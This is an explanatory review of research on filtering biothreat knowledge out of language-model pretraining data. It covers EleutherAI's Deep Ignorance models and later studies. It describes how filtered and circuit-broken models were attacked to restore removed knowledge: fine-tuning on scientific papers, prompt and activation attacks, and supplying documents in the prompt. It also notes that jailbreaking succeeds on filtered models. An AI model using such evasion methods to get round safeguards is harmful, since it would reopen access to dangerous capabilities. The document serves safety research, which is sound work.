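The filters' names are a little misleading, because the paper's main "weak" filter is as strict as the strong one for the first 500 billion tokens and differs only in the annealing stage. The team also trained one model that used the cautious classifier in both stages and another that used it in pretraining and only the blocklist in annealing.

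The extra-weak filter removed about 3.9 million pretraining documents. Applying Llama's 11% to everything the blocklist flagged gives a similar number, which suggests that a far more selective filter is possible. The agreement isn't independent confirmation, though, because the classifier was trained partly on Llama's labels.

### The training data

The pretraining text was about 500 billion tokens from DCLM, an English-language web collection, after the company Zyphra had removed duplicates. DCLM's makers had already used automatic filters to select for quality and variety, so the "unfiltered" baseline is unfiltered only with respect to biothreat knowledge.

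For annealing, O'Brien and colleagues borrowed the structure of OLMo 2's published mix. Half of the 50 billion tokens were DCLM pages that the model had not seen. Another 23% were scientific papers, 17% came from Flan (a collection of instructions and exam-style questions), and 7% came from Wikipedia. The rest was mostly questions and answers from the StackExchange websites. The mix has more science than OLMo 2's because the team wanted a baseline that did well on WMDP-Bio.

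The team usually made up for the removed text by repeating a small part of the filtered data until each filtered model had trained on 550 billion tokens, like the baseline. If the documents removed from pretraining were of average length, about 458 billion tokens remained, and the model trained on some 42 billion of them twice. Scientific papers are often long, so more text may have been repeated.

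For the weak filter's annealing data, the team replaced the removed documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared. These are close to the removed documents in subject but, if the classifier was right, lack the proxy knowledge. Most of the removed documents came from the scientific papers and DCLM, so replacing them with ordinary web pages would have given the model less science of every kind. A lower biology score could then have reflected a general shortage of science.

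The strong filter has no such supply, because it rejects everything that the blocklist flags. The model trained on its output probably saw less biomedical text overall than the baseline did. The weakly filtered model is the better test of whether a filter can remove proxy knowledge without affecting other knowledge of biology.

### Training from scratch

The team trained with GPT-NeoX, EleutherAI's public training library, and used the architecture of Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has 32 layers and represents each token as 4,096 numbers. Each training step covered about 4.2 million tokens, in passages of 2,048 tokens. Pretraining took 119,209 steps and annealing another 11,921. The learning rate rose briefly to 0.0003 at the start of pretraining, then fell along a curve to 0.000012. For annealing, the team raised it again, then lowered it to zero.

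These settings were the same for every condition, according to EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the documentation for the baseline model. But the released suite has only one baseline and one model for each combination of filters, so it does not directly measure how much randomness in training would make two runs on the same data differ.

The team used Pythia's design but trained the models from scratch, because any already trained model would have learned from unfiltered text. They used other companies' models to label and rewrite text for the filter.

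The experiment therefore depended much more on open data and open code than on open weights. It used Pythia's architecture, but another published design of similar size would probably have worked as well. EleutherAI was unusually well placed to do this work because it had written GPT-NeoX and used it to train Pythia.

### Compute

For a model with P parameters and D training tokens, O'Brien and colleagues put the compute at

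C = 8.32 × P × D = 8.32 × (6.86 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.14 × 10²² FLOP,

compared with about 2.3 × 10²² from the usual approximation, 6 × P × D.

Most of the difference comes from activation checkpointing, a way of saving memory that is unrelated to saving copies of the weights. The usual 6PD consists of about 2PD for the forward pass, which processes the text, and 4PD for the backward pass, which works out the changes to the weights. (The paper gives 2PD for the backward pass, which must be a slip, because its own total is 6PD.) The backward pass needs the intermediate numbers from the forward pass, and keeping them all takes a lot of memory. With activation checkpointing, the program discards most of them and recalculates them when needed. This amounts to a second forward pass and brings the total to about 8PD.

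The paper attributes the last 0.32PD to "other contributing factors". The published settings suggest two, which partly offset each other. The standard approximation omits part of the computation for attention, the operation that relates each token to the others in its passage. With 32 layers and 2,048-token passages, the omitted part is about 0.6PD. The 8PD figure also overstates the computation for the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back, by about 0.3PD. Together, these corrections give almost exactly the reported figure.

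The training ran on Nvidia H100 chips, which averaged 5.58 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or 56% of the maximum that Nvidia advertises. The time for one model follows:

(3.14 × 10²²) ÷ (5.58 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 5.6 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 15,632 chip-hours.

The team had 128 chips, so each model took about five days.

Even the most compute-intensive filtering setup, which applied both stages to all the data, used only 2.62 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.83% of the compute for one model. About two-thirds of that was used to have Llama 3.3 label and rewrite text for training the classifier. Running the classifier on the flagged documents took less than a third. A developer has to prepare the filter only once, so the percentage should be lower for a bigger model or for several models trained on the same filtered text.

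The FLOP count somewhat understates the practical burden because it excludes the text search and idle chip time. The full filtering run took about a day and a half on a cluster with 80 H100s. If it used all of them the whole time, it took about 2,880 chip-hours, or 18% of the chip-hours needed to train one model. That is still modest for a step that the team could reuse across models.

### Cost

A computing contract worth $476,000 covered all the pretraining runs. Training one complete model would cost about $31,000 at $2 per chip-hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues assumed for Olmo 3.

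The released models don't fully explain the gap. They appear to come from four pretraining runs, one unfiltered and three filtered, with some of the resulting models annealed in more than one way. Four pretraining runs and six annealing runs would take about 65,000 chip-hours, or $131,000 at the same price. O'Brien and colleagues don't break down the contract. Trial runs, hardware faults or a higher hourly price could account for the rest, and the team thanks its supplier, Prime Intellect, for help with hardware problems.

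The contract also didn't cover staff time or all of the computing. The company CoreWeave donated the chips for developing the filters, and the attempts to restore the missing knowledge ran on Isambard, a British academic cluster. Another group repeating the study with the published code and settings could probably spend much less on computing, but $31,000 per model is a minimum that assumes nothing goes wrong.

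### Closing shortcuts in the test

A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always picking the longest answer, so the test could make a filter look worse than it was. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter versions.

To make the first, the researchers gave three language models the four answer choices for each question without the question itself. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Llama 3.3 is unlikely to have got its score by memorising the questions, because its training data reportedly ended in December 2023 and WMDP-Bio came out in March 2024.

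All three models got the same 405 questions right, or 31.8% of the test. If their correct answers had been independent, all three would have been right on only about 14%, so they were probably responding to many of the same clues. The team discarded these questions and called the remaining 868 the "robust" subset. Some of the discarded questions may have been good, because someone who knows the subject can pick the right answer without seeing the question when only one of the four answers is a true statement about viruses.

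The other version is a cloze test, which hides the choices. The model receives the question followed by one candidate answer at a time, and the testing program calculates how probable the model finds that answer:

score(answer) = (1/n) × log p(answer | question),

where n is the length of the answer. The candidate with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by n matters because every extra word makes an answer less probable, and short answers would otherwise have a large advantage. The team left out 197 questions that make no sense without the choices, such as those with "all of the above" as an option. That left 1,076.

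Much of a model's score on the full test comes from skill at multiple-choice exams. The baseline model scored 52.8% on the full test, 43.2% on the robust subset and 36.3% on the cloze version. Other open models also scored much lower on the cloze version than on the full test. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 72.4% to 46.3%, and OLMo 2 7B fell from 67.3% to 42.9%.

The stricter tests leave little room for a filter to show an effect. The cloze score can fall by only about 11 points before it reaches the 25% expected from guessing. With 1,076 questions, the standard error of a single score is about 1.5 points, before allowing for any differences between training runs. This is precise enough to detect a filter that removes most of the knowledge, but often not to show which of two good filters is better. A baseline with more training would have helped, but the team stopped at 550 billion tokens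 to leave money for more filtered models.

### Other checks

A filtered model might also score badly because the filter removed many exam-like documents, leaving the model unfamiliar with multiple-choice questions. To check this, the team trained both the baseline and the weakly filtered model on 98,764 practice questions from MMLU, after using the blocklist to remove any with relevant biology. Both models gained about two points on the robust subset. The gap between them stayed almost the same, so lack of practice does not seem to explain it.

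To measure general ability, the team calculated two scores from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. One covers 53 subjects, leaving out the four closest to the filtered material. The other covers only high-school and college biology, knowledge that a good filter should preserve. Virology and medical genetics are excluded from both scores because they overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. The team also tested everyday physical reasoning (PIQA), predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) and choosing a sensible continuation of a scene (HellaSwag).

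All of these tests suit models that can only continue text. The Deep Ignorance models weren't trained as assistants, and EleutherAI warns that they often repeat themselves and don't follow instructions. Nobody could learn much by asking one of them for help with a laboratory procedure, whether or not its training data was filtered.

### What the team released

The suite has 18 models, all with 6.9 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues published them in one collection with the data and test questions:

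- six fully trained models, consisting of the baseline and five with different combinations of filters
- four models from the end of pretraining, before annealing: one unfiltered, one filtered with the blocklist alone, and two filtered with the classifier as well
- six models with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous text, applied to the baseline and two filtered models
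- two filtered models that also trained on deliberately false biology
- the complete pretraining and annealing data from before filtering
- the robust and cloze versions of WMDP-Bio, and the practice questions

The filtering and evaluation code is public too, although the team withheld the set of removed documents as a precaution.

Each model has 101 checkpoints from pretraining and 11 from annealing, roughly one for every 5 billion tokens, except the circuit-breaking models, which have only their final versions. The collection also includes entries for the original GPT-NeoX checkpoints of ten models, with the optimiser states needed to resume a run exactly. EleutherAI says it is still uploading these.

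The four models from before annealing may be the most useful to a group with little money. No released model combines filtered pretraining with unfiltered annealing, so the suite can't directly show how much biology 50 billion tokens of unfiltered annealing would restore. An outsider could find out by annealing one of the filtered models on the published, unfiltered mix. This would take one-eleventh of a full training run, or about 1,400 chip-hours, and cost roughly $2,800 at $2 per chip-hour.

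## What did the filtered models know, and how well did the ignorance last?

Filtering lowered the models' scores on both of the stricter versions of WMDP-Bio. On the cloze version, which hides the answer choices, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice version they lost up to half of the baseline's lead over guessing, but still beat chance comfortably. O'Brien and colleagues report these scores for the baseline and the two main filters:

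| Test | Baseline | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, robust multiple choice | 42.97% | 35.37% | 33.99% |
| WMDP-Bio, cloze | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.92% | 43.21% | 44.82% |
| PIQA (physical reasoning) | 76.44% | 75.73% | 76.88% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.08% | 47.29% | 54.05% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a scene) | 55.75% | 55.90% | 55.78% |

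The weak filter is as strict as the strong one in pretraining and looser only in annealing.

### Biology scores

O'Brien and colleagues wrote in EleutherAI's blog post that their best filters brought WMDP-Bio scores down to nearly random chance, which is 25% on both the cloze and multiple-choice versions. This is true only of the cloze scores. On the multiple-choice version, the weakly filtered model scored nine points above chance, more than five times the standard error for a test of 868 questions.

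The share of the baseline's lead over chance that a filter removed is

share removed = (baseline − filtered) ÷ (baseline − 25).

On multiple-choice questions, the strong filter removed 42% of the unfiltered model's lead over chance, and the weak filter removed 50%. On cloze questions, the strong filter removed all of that lead and the weak filter removed 84%.

Some of the filtered models' remaining score on the multiple-choice test may come from clues in the answer choices rather than knowledge of biology. The robust subset leaves out only the questions that all three of the team's guessing models got right from the answer choices alone. From those models' overall scores, we calculate that on the 868 remaining questions Llama 3.3 70B would still guess correctly 33.5% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 28.7% and OLMo 2 32B 26.8%. The best guesser would therefore get nearly as many right without seeing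 the questions as the filtered models did when they could see them. But the guessing models are much larger than the Deep Ignorance models and probably better at guessing, so the filtered models may well have kept some knowledge of biology too.

The 405 discarded questions turn out to be informative as well. The baseline got 73.3% of them right, the strongly filtered model 49.1% and the weakly filtered model 56.8%. These falls are larger than the ones on the robust questions. If the discarded questions had required no biology at all, filtering should hardly have changed the scores. Probably it takes some acquaintance with viruses to spot the one plausible statement about them. On the full test, with these questions included, the baseline scored 52.8% and the filtered models 39.9% and 41.2%. (The paper's tables differ slightly on the same models, by up to 0.7 points on the robust questions.)

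Neither filter clearly removed more knowledge than the other. The strong filter did better on cloze questions and the weak one on multiple choice, by margins that could easily be chance. The team also tried using the classifier in pretraining, which keeps many of the documents that the blocklist flags. The two models trained this way scored 35.25% and 36.75% on the robust questions, and 25.74% and 25.19% on cloze. These scores are close to those of the other two filtered models, so the blocklist was probably removing a lot of pretraining text for little benefit. Results for the extra-weak filter would be useful because it removed less than 1% of the pretraining documents, but the paper's table of filtering results doesn't include them.

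All four filtered models scored at least six points below the baseline on multiple choice and nine points below it on cloze. They come from only two filtered pretraining runs and share one baseline, so their results are not independent. But differences this large are unlikely to come from chance variation between runs.

### General knowledge

The weakly filtered model lost 0.1 points on MMLU and the strongly filtered model lost 1.7. Each model was trained only once, so the larger loss could be noise. Magnusson and colleagues found that changing only the random seed could shift scores by about that much, though in smaller models.

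The weakly filtered model's seven-point gain on LAMBADA is also uncertain, because another table in the paper gives the baseline 51.87% instead of 47.08%, which would shrink the gain to about two points. LAMBADA accounts for nearly all of this model's higher average across the four general tests. On the other three, the weakly filtered model averages 59.2% and the baseline averages 59.0%. It seems safest to conclude only that the weak filter did no measurable harm on these tests.

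O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that removing so much text made so little difference, and they think developers are more likely to filter too little than too much. That may be right, but these tests are poorly suited to detecting the harm from excessive filtering. The blocklist contains many terms from immunology and virology, and few questions about everyday physics or the last word of a story depend on either field. A vaccine researcher might notice a loss that MMLU doesn't measure. O'Brien has since written that the models' scores on MMLU's biology questions did not drop notably, and that replacing the removed documents with general biology repaired most of the damage to harmless knowledge, so filtering apparently did cause some.

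The filtered models' low WMDP-Bio scores aren't explained by unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions, since extra practice on MMLU questions left the gap between the models as wide as before. O'Brien and colleagues think the annealing data had already provided enough practice, because it included 28.6 million documents from Flan. Filtered models also did well on multiple-choice questions about biothreats when the prompt contained the answer, so they could evidently handle the format.

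### Extracting knowledge without retraining

The team compared filtering with two safeguards that developers apply after pretraining. The first, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's activations on dangerous text. The second combines circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations to bring out the unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to resist.

Circuit breaking lowered scores on ordinary multiple-choice questions more than filtering did, while filtering was slightly more effective on cloze questions. The team then tried to raise the scores by changing only the prompt. Filtered models resisted this better on average when the prompt included an automatically generated nonsense string, and circuit-broken models resisted it better when the prompt included other questions with their answers.

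A third kind of attack directly altered the models' internal activations. It raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly far but had little effect on their cloze scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions rather than facts about biology. The cloze results fit that explanation but don't prove it.

Developers can use both safeguards on the same model. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted the attacks through example questions and through activations better than models with filtering alone, and did about as well on the other tests.

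### Further training

Filtering was the most resistant to further training. Companies routinely fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents, so the team tested the effect of harmless text by training each model further on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biothreats. The circuit-broken models' WMDP-Bio scores soon recovered, while the filtered models' scores did not improve. The articles couldn't have taught the models about biothreats, so the circuit-broken models must still have had that knowledge in their weights. This is probably the best evidence in the paper that filtering produced ignorance and that circuit breaking had only hidden what the model knew.

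In the harder test, the team trained the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific papers, from the same collection that the question writers had drawn on. O'Brien and colleagues report that every model's score rose. The circuit-broken models returned to the baseline's level after a little of this training, while the filtered models were still noticeably below it at the end. On this measure, the effect of filtering lasted more than ten times as long as that of the safeguards applied after pretraining.

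"Tamper-resistant" has a fairly weak meaning here. The team counts a filtered model as resistant as long as it scores below the unfiltered baseline, so a model could recover much of the missing knowledge and still count as resistant.

The attack was long compared with earlier ones. In previous papers, researchers trying to restore biothreat knowledge to models of at least a billion parameters trained them for between 8 and 3,000 steps. Some of those attacks succeeded well before they ended, so the step counts don't measure how long each safeguard lasted.

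The ICLR version of the paper adds a test with text that the filter had removed. The team took the annealing documents that the classifier had scored as most likely to contain proxy knowledge and compared them with the scientific papers at an equal budget of about 150 million tokens. The removed documents raised scores less, especially on cloze questions. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that their main test was demanding, but add that the difference would probably shrink if an attacker had everything that the filter removed from pretraining.

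Other researchers have largely accepted the comparison with earlier safeguards. In October 2026, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* still described strict filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far. But *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that an ignorant model isn't necessarily hard to retrain, based partly on tests of two of the released models.

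### Is 300 million tokens enough?

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not very much. Each model originally trained on about 1,800 times as much text. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, while training one model from scratch took about five days on 128 chips. Anyone who can fine-tune a model for a hundred steps can almost certainly continue for thousands more at little extra cost.

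They respond that good data may be harder to get than computing time. They point out that WMDP and its collections of papers cost more than $200,000 to make, and suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help to assemble suitable text. Dangerous material should be harder to collect than a harmless proxy.

The $200,000 is a loose guide, though, because it also paid for the test questions and for the parts of the benchmark on chemistry and cybersecurity. Nobody knows how good the text has to be, either. If a rough collection works nearly as well as one selected by experts, data would not be much of an obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues say the effect of text quality is poorly understood and leave it to future work.

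The argument also depends on the attacker. Filtering greatly hinders someone who has no relevant documents, because fine-tuning on harmless data no longer brings the knowledge back. It hinders a well-funded group with trained biologists much less, because they could probably collect the text, although such a group may also need a language model less.

### Information in the prompt

A model can use facts it never learned if they are in the prompt. To measure this, the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from the labelled papers. In the closed-book version, the model being tested saw only the question. In the open-book version, it also saw the abstract, which contained the answer.

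The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book test but nearly as well as the baseline on the open-book test. O'Brien and colleagues compare the open-book test to using a search tool that always finds the right document, which real search tools don't. Still, the result shows that filtering leaves the ability to read about the subject largely intact. This isn't surprising, since the filtered models had learned to read from hundreds of billions of tokens about other things.

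Adding circuit breaking helped, because it disrupts the model whenever the subject comes up, wherever the information came from. Filtered models with circuit breaking did badly even on the open-book test. But further training easily removes circuit breaking. When the team fine-tuned the models and then gave them the abstracts, every combination of defences failed.

A footnote in the original version of the paper argued that if a search tool can find the harmful information, the model would add little danger, because a person could use the same tool without it. The team also saw an advantage for companies that keep their weights private. They could filter a model, then let it consult a database of sensitive biology only for trusted users. This could give legitimate researchers what they need while keeping the knowledge out of the weights. This approach doesn't help with open-weight models,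 because the developer can't control what people put in the prompt.

### Training on false documents

Training a model on false information might slow an attacker down more than filtering the information out, because the model would have to unlearn the errors before it could learn the facts. The team tested this by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the labelled papers in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice. The other replaced the content with garbled school-level cell biology and was close to nonsense. The team added these documents to the annealing data of filtered models.

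The false documents slightly slowed relearning as measured by multiple-choice questions, but on the other tests they did not help and often raised the filtered models' scores. O'Brien and colleagues had not expected this, partly because Anthropic had earlier implanted false beliefs in a similar way. They suggest that even false text about biology made the models more familiar with the field's vocabulary, and so better at picking out likely answers. They also had Claude rewrite each paper separately, so the errors in different documents may not have agreed, and the models may never have formed a consistent false belief. A more carefully constructed set of documents might do better.

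### Knowledge and propensities

Filtering seems to work better against some kinds of unwanted behaviour than others. Other groups that had filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text from pretraining data found that the filtered models were sometimes easier to jailbreak after safety training than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues attacked a filtered and an unfiltered 1.7-billion-parameter model from one of these studies. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, and considerably more likely to comply with a harmful request after seeing examples of compliance.

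They explain the difference by distinguishing knowledge from propensities. A propensity is a tendency to respond in a certain way, such as insulting people or trying to help with a harmful request, and it requires no precise information. Any model that has learned ordinary English has most of what it needs to be rude, and a few examples can bring the behaviour out. Knowledge, such as the result of a particular virology experiment, is precise and appears in only a small share of the training documents. If a filter removes those documents, the model has nowhere else to learn it.

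The groups that filtered for toxicity had offered a different explanation, that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this may be true of propensities but not of knowledge. A model doesn't need to know how to make a pathogen more dangerous in order to be unhelpful to someone who asks.

The distinction is plausible and fits the results so far, but the authors present it as speculation. The biology and toxicity experiments used different models, data and tests, and only the toxicity models had been trained as assistants, so any of these differences could explain some of the contrast. A better test would filter one copy of the same text for biology and another for toxicity, train the same model design on each, and attack both models in the same way. Some abilities also don't fit neatly into either category. Troubleshooting experiments, for example,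 probably draws on both specific facts and general reasoning learned from across the training data, and a filter could remove only the facts.

Filtering keeps information from a model but doesn't teach it to refuse, so a filtered model will try to help if it has access to the missing information.

### How far the results generalise

All the Deep Ignorance models are the same size and handle only text. They are also weak for that size. On the full WMDP-Bio test, the baseline scored more than 14 points below OLMo 2 7B, which trained on far more text.

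Testing a single model size can't show whether filtering works better or worse in stronger models. A stronger model might learn more from the relevant documents that slip past the filter, or work out some of the missing facts from general biology. But it would also learn more from unfiltered data, so the same filter could produce a larger gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues call for experiments at several sizes.

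WMDP-Bio tests only factual knowledge, and the team notes that real biological risk may depend on other abilities, such as interpreting images or using software tools. A low score is weak evidence about whether a model with access to documents and tools could guide someone through a project. The team also tried only the attacks it thought of and tuned, so the worst case could be worse than anything it measured.

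### O'Brien's reassessment

Some of the early publicity overstated the results. The filtered models' scores rose with further training, and the models could use dangerous information as soon as someone supplied it. Yet in the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, Casper said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after attempts at further training. The press release also said the filter removed only the relevant material, but by the team's own labels, about nine in ten of the web documents the blocklist flagged were harmless.

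*Deep Ignorance* was more careful. It called filtering a promising layer of defence, reported the open-book results in its abstract, and recommended combining several safeguards. Even so, its lead author, O'Brien, came to think it had given too favourable an impression of filtering. In autumn 2026 O'Brien, who has since been building Geodesic Research, a laboratory for compute-intensive safety research, wrote that filtering alone is not enough to make open-weight models safe, because attackers can still fine-tune a model on relevant data or put the information in its prompt. He cited *Deep Ignorance* and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

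O'Brien did not withdraw any of the measurements. He thought the paper should have emphasized that filtering prevents a model from learning something but is not enough when anyone can modify the weights. He also worried that companies would treat filtering as a complete solution. In his view, developers of open-weight models should invest heavily in methods that stop a model from learning dangerous subjects later or reasoning about them in a prompt, and no one yet knows how to do that reliably.

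He was most critical of the footnote about search tools. He wrote that in the summer of 2025, chatbots gave no obvious help to an attacker who already had a search tool and the relevant documents. By autumn 2026, a group of Claude agents was running his experiments day and night and helping him enormously, even though he already knew how to program. A capable model might help a biologist with the right papers in the same way, whether or not it had already learned what was in them. This seems a good objection, because much of a model's usefulness may come from working through information, and filtering doesn't remove that ability.

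The replies to O'Brien were mostly about how companies behave. One reader had seen little about filtering from developers of open-weight models, and asked which companies were treating it as a robust solution. Another argued that developers that advertise filtering tend to release weak models, so it hardly matters if the filter fails. O'Brien disagreed, and gave the Chinese company Moonshot as a possible example of a developer that had announced filtering and built a highly capable model. Neither reader disputed that fine-tuning and prompts can get around a filter.

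Some critics think filtering is close to pointless for this reason. Even if a filter worked perfectly, they say, a model could look up what it didn't know. The developer would then need a way to stop it from using what it found, such as monitoring its conversations, and a developer with reliable monitoring wouldn't need the filter. This is a reasonable argument about a model that a company runs on its own computers. With an open-weight model, the developer can't monitor conversations, and users can train away refusals. O'Brien made this point earlier in 2026, when he was more optimistic about filtering, and it still applies. Filtering at least forces an attacker to find the documents and supply them. None of the safeguards the team applied after pretraining could do that for long.

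## What have later experiments on open data and models added?

*Deep Ignorance* tested one model size, one subject and one family of filters. Other researchers have since varied all three, usually with smaller models and harmless subjects in place of biothreats. Their results mostly show that filtering reduces knowledge of the filtered subject more in larger models, but they differ widely on how quickly further training can restore that knowledge.

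### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter must keep or delete a whole web page, even if only two of its sentences concern the unwanted subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the relevant tokens. They had some reason to worry about stray sentences, because GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had picked up basic French from English documents, apparently from French phrases quoted in them.

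They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, using about 20 tokens per parameter. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, because models this small can't show whether a filter removes dangerous abilities. The models could barely learn even medicine, and in early trials on the ordinary FineWeb collection, the largest ones did badly on medical tests.

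The first difficulty was labelling individual tokens, since "virus" can belong to medicine in one sentence and to computer security in another. Rathi and Radford started with a publicly available sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They picked out 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. They used these labels to train a much smaller classifier that could label the whole collection with little compute.

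Researchers tested two ways of filtering the labelled medical tokens. With loss masking, the model still reads the tokens but does not learn to predict them. Removal also replaces each token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. The researchers compared token filtering with document filtering on models of 521 million parameters, varying the share of text filtered from 3% to 50%. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced the models' ability in biology less than document filtering did.

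When the researchers flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. They could compensate by lowering the classifier's threshold so that it removed more text of every kind. This worked better in larger models, but it made the models somewhat worse at everything. Developers of a biothreat filter would probably face the same trade-off, because expert labels are scarce.

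This experiment required the training text itself, because the filter has to act on each token before the model learns from it. Rathi and Radford wrote and published their own training code.

### The 7,000-fold slowdown

The paper's headline figure comes from a measure called compute slowdown. It starts from text loss, the average of −log p over the tokens in a text, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. Training unfiltered models of several sizes gives a curve of medical loss against training compute, and the researchers find the point on the curve where the loss equals that of a filtered model:

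compute slowdown = C_filtered ÷ C_match,

where C_filtered is the compute that went into the filtered model and C_match is the compute at which unfiltered training reaches the same medical loss. For the models with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering. In other words, the token-filtered model predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute.

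The contrast is so large partly because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If each tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 10%, a 30-fold slowdown would mean a medical loss 17% above the baseline's, and a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss 50% above it. Token removal is still clearly better by this measure, but the gap is much smaller than the 230-fold difference between the slowdowns.

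The larger figure, 7,000-fold, is also less certain. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest run took about 3.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Dividing that by 7,000 gives roughly an eighth of the compute used for the smallest model in the study, so the estimate seems to depend on extrapolating the curve well below the range of the trained models. The 30-fold figure falls comfortably within that range.

The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Their scores in other sciences stayed about the same, though token filtering lowered biology scores slightly. Token and document filtering differed more when the models had to write answers to health questions. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Claude Sonnet 4, as judge, rated the token-filtered models' answers at least ten times lower for correctness than the baseline's, while document filtering lowered the ratings less.

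### Larger models

Casper and colleagues list the effect of model and data size among the open problems for filtering. Rathi and Radford found that the slowdown grew with model size for both token and document filtering. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the evidence to five billion parameters while looking for a cheaper substitute for filtering.

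Roland and colleagues consider a developer who wants to give different users different abilities. For example, virologists might get a model that knows virology, while the public gets one that doesn't. With filtering, the developer has to pretrain a separate model for each combination of subjects. Roland and colleagues instead attach a small module to each layer for every sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, training always updates the virology module but updates the rest of the model only some of the time. Deleting the module afterwards removes most of what the model learned about virology. With five combinations of subjects, this takes a fifth of the compute that filtering would.

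The team needed filtered models as a comparison for testing the method, and the results from those models are useful in themselves. As models grew from 50 million to five billion parameters, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on the rest. The team used public data: FineWeb-Edu, code from The Stack, general papers from arXiv, and virology papers from Europe PMC. Virology is a closer stand-in for biothreat knowledge than general medicine is.

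Filtering was easier in this study than it would be in practice, because the team already knew which collection each virology paper came from. When Roland and colleagues left some of the sensitive text unlabelled, the modules removed far more of the unwanted ability than filtering did. The modular models also resisted retraining better than models that had undergone unlearning, but the test used only about half a million tokens per subject. The team expects that retraining on more text would restore some of the ability, even in filtered models.

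Five billion parameters is still small, and the trend might not continue in larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that a capable enough model could learn a dangerous subject from the few passages a filter misses, or from examples in its prompt. Filtering would then become less effective beyond some model size, which researchers can't identify by testing models this small.

### Protein language models

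Some of the models that worry biosecurity researchers are protein language models, which process sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, rather than ordinary language. They train by learning to fill in missing amino acids. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations trained such models from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They used the ESM-2 design, which has fairly well-documented training code, and took their data from UniRef50, a public database of protein sequences.

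At each model size, the researchers compared a model trained on unfiltered data with models trained on data from which they had removed nested sets of proteins. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, and the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. Every model trained for the same number of steps, on about 315 billion tokens. Evo 2's developers never trained matched baselines like these.

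Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting viral sequences, and the effect grew with each increase in model size. Predictions for other proteins barely changed. The team also tested whether the models could predict how a mutation affects a protein. From the smallest model size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered models on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

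Casper and colleagues also ask whether unsafe abilities can emerge from the harmless data that a filter approves. In the protein models, they mostly did not. To do well on a family of viruses, the models depended heavily on sequences from that family, and removing one group of viruses had little effect on performance on the others. But the 36% figure shows that some ability carried over from non-viral proteins. Text about ordinary biology might help a language model more, since such text can state general principles outright.

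The team concluded that filtering was moderately effective but could be reversed at relatively low cost. That cost rose with model size, so it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. The team trained each configuration only once, so the comparisons between sizes are less certain.

The researchers considered this conclusion a possible information hazard. They published it because they thought people should know that other safeguards are needed, but withheld the model weights, the filtered and excluded data, and the code for the reversal experiments. The paper describes how to construct the datasets and train the models, so another well-equipped group could repeat the work from public sequences, but it would have to pay for the pretraining again and could not check the original models directly.

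### Suppression during pretraining

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained on some of the documents that a filter would normally discard. Their method, also called DETER, pretrains on filtered text, but after every 50 steps it takes one step of gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training update to make the model worse at predicting a batch of removed documents. This adds about 2% to the compute and a third to a half to the memory requirement.

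The two researchers work at EPFL, a university in Lausanne, and needed no more than five chips at a time. They trained models with between 113 million and 1.03 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, again at about 20 tokens per parameter. They took their model design, definition of medicine and most of their tests from Rathi and Radford. Their filter removed the most medical 20% of the text, and the suppression steps used the most medical 5%. Because these steps have to alternate with normal pretraining, the researchers could not have added them to someone else's finished model.

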